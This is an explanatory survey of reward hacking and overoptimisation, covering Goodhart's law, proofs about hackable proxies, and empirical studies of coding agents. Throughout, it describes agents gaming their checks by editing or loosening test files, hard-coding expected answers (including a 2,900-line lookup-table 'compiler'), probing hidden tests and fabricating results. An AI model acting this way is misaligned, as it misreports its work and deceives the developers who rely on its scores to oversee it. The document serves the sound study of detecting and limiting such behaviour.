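# Reward hacking through many small steps: when to stop optimising an imperfect reward

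## Imperfect rewards and the decision when to stop

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score without giving its designers what they wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owners want everything in its place. If the reward measures only how little clutter is visible, the robot can learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

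Reward hacking can develop gradually. Training changes a system through many small adjustments, and an agent on a long task may take hundreds of small actions. Each step can raise the score slightly and look acceptable when inspected, even though nobody would have approved the combined result. Whoever runs the process has to decide when to stop, usually without being able to observe directly what they care about.

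### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose an AI agent is given a description of a function and writes the code for it. A checking program runs the code on ten test cases that the agent can see, and the reward is 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action it might take next in a given situation. In practice, the policy of current agents is a trained language model, and each training update changes the model's parameters slightly to make rewarded behaviour more probable.

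The designers want code that works on every input, that other people can maintain, and that breaks nothing else. The agent's *true reward* is how well its behaviour serves those aims. Expert reviewers can estimate it for a few programs, at some cost, but nobody can measure it in full. The ten tests supply a *proxy reward*, the measurable score that training uses. For work that no test can score, such as an essay, developers often build the proxy from human opinion. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements.

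The agent gets a reward of exactly 1 whether it passes the ten tests by writing a correct function, by writing a function that looks up and returns the ten expected answers, or by editing the test file so that everything passes. Looking up the answers satisfies the task as literally stated, but editing the test file breaks a constraint that the designers took for granted. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases in much the same way.

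Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this setting mathematically (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker scores the answers). They divide answers into correct ones, hacks, which pass the checker but are wrong, and rejected ones. If p is the share of answers that pass, and q is the share of passing answers that are hacks, then correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. Some invented numbers show what can follow:

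| Stage of training | Answers that pass (p) | Hacks among those (q) | Correct answers, p(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 28% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 36% |
| Late | 90% | 70% | 27% |

The proxy reward climbs throughout. The true reward goes up and comes down again.

### Goodhart's law and its curve

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more normally score higher, so marks are a fair guide to knowledge. But if students have a strong enough reason to chase marks, some will cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

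*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the developer pushes on the proxy, measured for example by the number of training steps or the number of candidate answers from which a program picks the highest scorer. As the pressure increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. The range beyond the peak is *overoptimisation*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime where more proxy reward strictly means less true reward.

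Researchers can plot the true reward only if they can measure it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled the proxy's training data, and its scores served as the true reward. As optimisation against the proxy continued, the gold score rose steeply, then more slowly, and then declined.

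The curve does not always turn down. Karwowski and colleagues optimised imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross, and the curve turned down in 19.3% of their experiments. They generated the proxies by blending pairs of random reward functions, so the figure does not carry over to language models, but it shows that a decline is common though not certain. They trace the decline to the geometry of the set of possible policies. In the simplest simulations of Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the initial share of hacks among passing answers. Correctness fell from the start when that share was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and kept rising throughout training when it was 10%.

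Moya and colleagues also produced a severe case with a small language model. The task was to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can get a near-perfect proxy score while failing almost completely at the task. It doesn't show how often this happens, because they planted the hint and began with a model that already produced hacks.

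The proxy curve doesn't show where the true reward peaks. Moya and colleagues prove that if the training record contains every prompt, answer, checker verdict and parameter value, but no other information about correctness, no analysis of it can tell a run with hacks from a run without them, because the record would look the same either way. Finding the peak therefore takes an *independent check*, a measure of the true reward that plays no part in training, such as hidden tests or expert review. The check may also have to be frequent, because the true reward can collapse suddenly while the proxy keeps rising, as in the published training curves that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point to in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

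### Why a better proxy does not settle the matter

One might hope to avoid the question of when to stop by finding a proxy that is safe to push without limit. Skalse and colleagues worked out what such a proxy would have to be like. Write P(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and T(π) for its total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

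P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

Moving from π to π′ improves the score but makes the behaviour worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, because a choice that scores higher on this proxy is then never worse for the owner.

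That safety disappears once the robot can randomise its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, earning 0.6 in both proxy and true reward. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, earning 0.5 in proxy reward and 1.5 in true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but earns less than half as much true reward.

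Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions by probability, as language models do), a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same total, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their abstract mentions only the trivial case. The theorem also holds when only policies that already score close to the maximum are considered. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result in a way that applies directly to small steps. Unless the two rewards rank policies identically, or one of them is trivial, at least one policy can be changed slightly in a way that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Training need not make that change, and early in a run the steps that raise the proxy fastest often raise the true reward too.

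Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues show that for such sets there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that does not simply copy the true ranking, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a technical condition missing from the theorem. This is of limited help to a developer choosing among, say, twenty finished versions of a system, because the proxy the developer actually uses may not be one of these.

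The impossibility result may matter less in practice because it relies on a definition that Skalse and colleagues themselves call "arguably too strict". Under that definition, a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition. It starts from a *base policy*, a known starting point such as the model before reinforcement learning, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated over the situations that this policy meets. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earned.

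The verdict on a run depends on the definition used. In the invented table above, a run that ended at 32% correct after passing a peak of 36% would have overoptimised. It would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it would still beat the base policy's 28%. Anyone judging another person's decision to stop needs to know whether the aim was to come near the peak or only to stay above the starting point.

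On either definition, the extent of the optimisation is what matters. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the set of possible policies or the optimisation itself, unless we stop optimising rewards altogether.

### Three places where the steps are small

The decision when to stop is most familiar from training runs. Each update changes the policy slightly, and the next update starts from the changed policy. The person in charge decides how often to consult an independent check, what result should end the run, and which saved copy of the model to keep. A *stopping rule* is a condition for ending the run, fixed in advance because a rising proxy can always be used to justify a little more training once the run is under way.

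Small steps also occur within a single task, after training, when the model's parameters no longer change. The coding agent runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the code and runs the tests again. Each edit may be sensible, but thirty of them may produce code full of special cases that work for the ten tests and little else. The agent may also carry out *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, it may copy the test file, loosen the tests in the copy, and then redirect the checker to the copy. During a task, someone has to decide how many attempts to allow, which actions need a person's approval, and when the agent should hand back unfinished work.

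Optimisation can also happen across successive versions of a system, when a developer repeatedly replaces the current version with one that scores higher. This requires no training, since picking the highest scorer from fifty candidates also optimises the proxy. *Drift* is a series of accepted changes that together lower the true reward. The developer decides whether to accept each candidate, and the decision depends heavily on which version the candidate is compared with. A candidate can look fine beside its predecessor but poor beside the version that people originally trusted.

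### Two ways to measure how far an agent has moved

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all possible actions, of the action's new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

Suppose that on some task the base policy writes an honest solution with probability 0.9 and looks up the test answers with probability 0.1, and that after training each has probability 0.5. The divergence from the base policy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51 nats. Now suppose the same change happens over four versions, with the probability of looking up answers rising from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Each version diverges from the previous one by between 0.02 and 0.045 nats, for a total of only about 0.12. A limit of 0.05 nats per version would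 accept all four, while a limit of 0.2 nats from the base policy would reject the version with probability 0.4.

KL divergence also measures optimisation pressure, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted their gold score against it. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward. The limit is 2σ at two nats and 4σ at eight, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the KL divergence, even before true reward starts to decline.

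An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy takes each action in each state, counted over whole runs. Suppose the coding agent takes 100 actions per run. As long as the tests are intact, each action has a small chance of altering them, and once altered they stay that way. Under the base policy the chance is 0.1% per action, and training raises it to 1%. The occupancy measures are then:

| State and action | Base policy | After training |
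|---|---|---|
| Tests intact, works on the code | 95.1% | 62.8% |
| Tests intact, alters the tests | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Tests altered, carries on | 4.8% | 36.6% |

Multiplying each row by the reward for that state and action, and adding, gives the average reward per action. If work on the code with the tests intact is worth 1 and everything else 0, the true reward falls from 0.95 to 0.63. (Formal definitions usually also give later actions less weight, which the table leaves out.)

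The policy has hardly changed in any one decision. The KL divergence is about 0.014 nats for each action taken while the tests are intact, and about 0.9 nats in total over the run. The total reflects the change, but it would be the same if the rare action were harmless and had no later consequences. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer to compare occupancy measures, which capture the states an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes.

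## How acceptable steps add up to a bad result

Steps that each look acceptable can add up to harm because improving the proxy worsens something it leaves out, because the developer mistakes measurement error for improvement, or because each accepted step changes the conditions for judging the next.

### Gains at the expense of what the proxy omits

Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between adding features to a program (a) and maintaining its code (b). The true reward is ln a + ln b, so each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only a. The agent starts at a = 2 and b = 8. As it moves effort from maintenance to features, the true reward rises from 2.77 to a peak of 3.22 at a = 5, and then falls.

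Now suppose a reviewer can measure the true reward exactly and rejects any step that lowers it by more than 0.3. If the agent moves one unit at a time, the three steps after the peak lower the true reward by 0.04, 0.13 and 0.27, and the reviewer accepts them all. The next step would lower it by 0.58, so the agent stops at a = 8, where the true reward is 0.45 below its peak and back where it started. With steps of half a unit, the agent stops at a = 8.5, where the true reward is 0.67 below its peak and lower than at the start.

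| Size of each step | Where the agent ends | True reward lost since the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 8 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | a = 8.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | a = 9.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | a = 9.7 | 2.15 |

The reviewer limits the loss per step, and each smaller step loses less, so the total loss grows without limit as the steps shrink. If the reviewer instead limited the total loss since the best point so far to 0.3, the agent would be stopped at a = 7 with unit steps and at a = 7.5 with any of the smaller step sizes.

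*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. The true reward U, which the paper calls the human's utility, is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. The human gives the agent a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of those. The agent changes the world continuously, by any route, and eventually pushes the proxy to its highest attainable value, or upwards without limit if there is no highest value.

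Under their main theorem, optimisation eventually takes the human's utility down to any given level u or below, however low u is, if two conditions hold. First, for every u, the possible states with utility at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, some attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. If compactness fails, the agent can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

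The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all those with utility at least u. Slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits and spending the freed resources on one it counts gives another possible state with a higher proxy score. That state must have utility below u, and so must any state with the highest possible proxy score. An agent that keeps approaching that score therefore eventually ends up with utility below u.

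The features example meets both conditions, because b can fall towards zero and ln b has no lower limit. If something outside the agent's control kept b at 4 or more, the agent would end at a = 6, only 0.04 below the peak. So the damage depends heavily on how far the omitted quantity can fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource put into an attribute, to explain why utility first rises and then falls. In the example, sensitivity is 1/a for features and 1/b for maintenance. Features have the higher sensitivity at the start, so moving effort to them raises utility. The two sensitivities are equal at a = 5, and after that each transfer loses more utility from maintenance than it gains from features.

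Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Every other pair they tried as a proxy also eventually led to a loss of utility.

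The theorem covers optimisation that runs to its limit against an unchanging proxy. It does not predict when the peak comes, so it cannot be used to choose a stopping point. It also requires a trade-off, and an agent with spare resources can improve the proxy for a while without taking from anything else. But a small error in the proxy can be enough to cause a bad result. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate goal, and the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at that goal and never goes on to the final one.

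Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the example this is safe but useless, because all ten units are in use and the agent cannot increase a without reducing b. They also concede that it is hard to stop an agent from changing a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

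The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always counts the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Small enough steps then raise utility until the sensitivities are equal, which in the example happens exactly at the peak. This requires a human who knows the current sensitivities and can react faster than the agent changes the world. It also requires an agent that takes from an omitted attribute only to increase a counted one. Without that last assumption, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the agent off at once.

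### Selection on noise

Harm can also accumulate without any trade-off. Suppose a developer tests 100 proposed changes to an agent, each of which would lower the true reward by 0.1. The test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer accepts every change with a measured gain above zero. About 46 changes will pass. Their measured gains add up to about 35, while the true reward falls by about 4.6.

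More testing helps slowly. Repeating each test and averaging the results reduces the error by the square root of the number of repeats:

| Tests per change | Changes accepted | Total gain measured | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | +35 | −4.6 |
| 4 | 42 | +15 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 16 | +0.8 | −1.6 |

Testing several candidates at once increases the risk. If the developer tests four such changes per round, with independent measurement errors, and accepts the one that measures best, provided its measured effect is above zero, the chance of accepting a harmful change each round rises from 46% to 92%.

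Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove the corresponding result for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score better. If all candidate changes are equally harmful and every round uses fresh test items, performance drifts downwards even though every accepted change shows a measured gain.

They then tested this in practice by having small models from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The loop selected candidates using the same small set of test items in every round, and the researchers used 600 separate items as an independent check. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace. In a study whose design they had fixed in advance, loops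 with 16 test items ended with scores on those items 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the separate items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The loops' own scores exaggerated their progress far more than the loops reduced accuracy. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-item loops finished 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, within the margin of error, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. On a question-sorting task, they made real gains of about 14 points. An earlier exploratory run had shown a loss on the banking task, but the loss did not recur. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for each accepted change, had reported similar degradation.

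The danger is greatest when the system is already good and real improvements are rare. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model from a competent instruction, using 16 test items. The reported gains on the two sorting tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on separate items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A developer who relied on the reported gains would have continued optimising.

### Earlier steps change how later ones count

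Real loops may have drifted less than the theorem suggests because they reuse their test items. An accepted version keeps the lucky score that got it accepted, and later candidates have to beat that score. Suppose the current version answers 60% of questions correctly overall but got 12 of its 16 test items right. A better candidate that answers 70% correctly has only about a one in four chance of getting 13 or more right, if its luck is independent of the current version's. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It blocks some harmful changes and some good ones. In their runs, changes accepted against a previously selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points with 16 items, compared with 9.7 points in the model without lock-in. Lock-in could explain the difference, but they did not isolate the cause.

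In training, early steps more often speed up the later ones. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the algorithm reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and one is a hack that passes. If the other 15 all fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight honest answers also pass, it is only 0.9 above. The same hack therefore gets over four times as much reinforcement on a prompt the model cannot yet solve honestly as on one it solves honestly about half the time.

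Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs for *SimHack*, using programming problems with known loopholes. Hacking took over earlier when training started with the easy problems than under many other orderings. They suggest a similar explanation, that starting with the easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, and correct answers to those are too rare to compete with the hacks.

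Deng and colleagues also estimated how much reinforcing a hack on one prompt makes hacking more likely on others. The prompts with the largest estimated influence drew answers such as a function that returns fixed values for the visible examples and 0 for everything else. Honest failures were more common, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated training. The estimates are indirect because they come from a fitted simulator. Still, when the researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings of the prompts, hacking became dominant in real runs 96.6% later on average than under four baseline orderings.

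Early training can make a model more likely to learn to hack later, even if its hacking rate is near zero when that training ends. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. When the experimenters first fine-tuned the others on example answers, their hacking rates were still near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but all of them learned to hack within 100 steps. In two of them, the rate peaked between 80% and 90%.

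Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, replaced a flawed reward with a sound one partway through training. This suppressed visible hacking, but when they questioned the model about given solutions, it could still identify gaps between the proxy tests and the task. Hacking returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. So a developer who repairs a proxy and sees the hacking stop can't assume that the model is as it was before the hacking began.

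Order also matters within a single task, as in multi-step reward hacking.

### Gradual and sudden harm

A developer who waits for the first signs of a decline in true reward may stop too late, because the decline can be sudden. In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the larger agents ended with a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a different kind of behaviour, which they called a *phase transition*.

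In one traffic setting, the agent controls cars joining a motorway. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average traffic speed. Smaller agents learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped their own cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average commute time also rose because the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

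The proxy and true reward remained positively correlated in most settings, including some where hacking occurred, so a good correlation gave little protection. Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors, which compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of five test sets. Each set had only 10 to 23 agents, so the scores are rough.

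These transitions appeared across separately trained agents of increasing size. A proxy that worked on a small model can therefore fail abruptly on a larger one, so a developer who scales up needs a new independent check. The comparison doesn't measure how quickly the true reward falls within one run, which a stopping rule depends on.

Later work has examined single runs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on scores from a second model acting as judge, and planted a known bias in the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They used the score without the bonus as their reference for quality. Hacking developed in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They counted it as having started only when the gap between the two scores was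 widening and high-scoring answers frequently used the shortcut.

Wang and colleagues describe the shortcut's emergence as gradual, but in five of the six runs its use rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. In the sixth run, which gave a bonus for a rigid format that was hard for the model to produce, the shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers.

Both descriptions can be right. For example, suppose the hacking rate starts at 0.1% and the odds of a hack (hacks divided by other answers) double every ten training steps.

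| Training step | Share of answers that are hacks | Hacks expected in a sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 33 | 1% | 2 |
| 68 | 10% | 20 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 131 | 90% | 180 |

The growth is perfectly steady, but a developer who watches the hacking rate sees almost nothing for 30 steps, and then hacking takes over. Suppose the developer checks every 50 steps and stops optimising if the hacking rate has reached 10%. At step 50 the rate is about 3%, so optimisation continues, and by step 100 the rate is 50%. When growth is fast, the interval between checks matters as much as the threshold.

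A long stretch of training without reward hacking gives little reassurance that hacking won't appear later. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, the shortcuts that tended to accompany good answers early in training took hold first, and those that accompanied poor answers took hold last. Hacking through self-praise, for example, began only after more than 450 steps.

A developer also cannot time the checks by measuring how often the model hacks before training. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks. Onset differed between repeated runs of the same recipe, and some models that hacked more at the start reached it much later than others. Even five full trial runs of a recipe predicted the median onset of further runs with a typical error of 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11%.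 They tested it only on Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and only on prompts from the same pool, so it is unproven on larger systems.

Other signs of trouble may appear before the hacking rate rises. Beigi and colleagues trained models to write programs against an incomplete set of tests, the proxy tests, which a program could also trick, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. In one model, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell to 0.12, while the share that passed the proxy tests reached 0.86. Before outright tricks became dominant, the model went through a stage of writing programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete ones. A developer can detect that stage by running the complete tests, but not by counting only outright tricks.

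During training, they also asked the model whether each of a fixed set of solutions was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. The answers showed growing awareness of gaps in the tests before hacking became common, and helped to predict which versions would hack later. But a model can understand the gaps without exploiting them, as it did under the sound reward, so a developer who stopped at every such sign would end some harmless runs.

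The best detector in the study by Wang and colleagues located the onset of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Because it compares early outputs with late ones, it is more useful for choosing which saved copy of the model to return to than for early warning. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking altogether in three of the six runs.

Sometimes the true reward falls from the start, as in the simulations by Moya and colleagues that began with many hacks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for some cases of selection without training, where a program picked the answers that a reward model scored highest. A developer who waits for the true reward to peak will miss the problem, and will recognise it only by comparing the selected answers with the unselected ones.

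## How often current agents exploit their rewards, and what follows

Before optimising an agent, a developer needs some idea of how likely it is to hack its reward. Published rates for recent models range from below 1% to above 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what testers counted as a hack.

### Tests with known loopholes

The most direct way to measure reward hacking is to give agents tasks they can cheat on and count how often they do. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes such rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 safety tests. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

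A rate of 0.8% is a fifth of one scenario out of 25, so the figures must average over repeated runs or partial scores. This makes low rates hard to interpret. A model would score 4% if it hacked in every run of one scenario and never in the others, but also if it hacked in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A developer could avoid one kind of task in the first case, but no task would be safe in the second. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide for this to matter, but two models at 0.8% and 4.1% could rank differently on another set of scenarios.

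Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, which also makes models that the tracker ranks. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open models ranked among the worst on reward hacking, so the partnership doesn't seem to have helped them there.

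Anthropic has tested agents on coding problems that they can pass only by cheating. The online notes *Reward Hacking*, which summarise Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, give a hacking rate of 37.5%, lower than that of any previous model. The rate was still 20.0% when the prompt told the model not to hack.

### Visible and hidden tests in long coding tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking on large programs. It set coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that it can run repeatedly while it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and a hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting,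 joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

Their measure is the *reward hacking gap*, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Over roughly 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones. Runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points across the three procedures for choosing which draft to improve next. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

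Gaps were larger on longer programs, though less consistently than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a rise of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27, and this is the rise in the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

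The most blatant hack came from an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and its own "compiler" looked up the answers there. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the lookup table scored higher.

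Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate hacking, but they include it in the gap. The visible score alone misleads developers in either case, but a large gap alone isn't evidence that an agent cheats.

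Part of the gap may also come from differences between the two sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimised on their tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check for this, while the visible tests cover ordinary features of the language. Zhao and colleagues present the result as hacking of the test suite that the compiler's developers had used, but the result also shows that a gap of 14.5 points can arise without any optimisation against the visible tests. A gap of zero can be misleading too, because compilers that didn't work at all also had no gap.

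Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

More attempts did not reliably help either, and in several settings the gap widened as the agent kept working. The pattern is clearer in an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix. Agents had 100 steps to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy was the program's speed on its own, and the real measure was the training speed of a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with an improved proxy exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

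This fits the pattern of early gains being real and later ones not, but the study probably overcounts hacks. It counted a hack whenever the proxy improved and the real measure did not. Suppose a program accounts for 1% of training time and the agent legitimately doubles its speed. Training becomes only 0.5% faster, so a small measurement error can cause the study to record a hack.

### Cheating and the length of tasks an agent can do

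Cheating can also spoil measurements of a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks before OpenAI released the model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

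eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes two of the tricks. The model made intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. The first is a multi-step hack.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts the three cheating attempts as failures, 57% if the tester discards them and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

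METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and a third treatment gave a value in between. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the highest estimate extrapolates far beyond the tasks tested. METR considers none of the estimates reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

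METR could count only the cheating it detected, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. But OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own report on the model, as quoted by R&D World.

### A small world with an exact hidden score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used simple games in which they could measure the true reward exactly. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of games played on small grids, into text for language models. In some of these games, the agent sees one reward while the program also tracks a hidden reward for what the designers wanted.

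In one game, a short path crosses a penalised square. The visible reward deducts points there only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward deducts them every time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single tile instead.

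These average rewards don't convert into a hacking rate, and the difference between the visible and hidden rewards can even have the wrong sign. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini scored higher on the hidden reward (12.7) than on the visible one (9.4), although it had found the loop.

The prompts also left out the aim of each game. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They argue that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the failures, because a related model scored 48.4 without the instruction. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so some of the apparent reward hacking probably came from uncertainty about the task.

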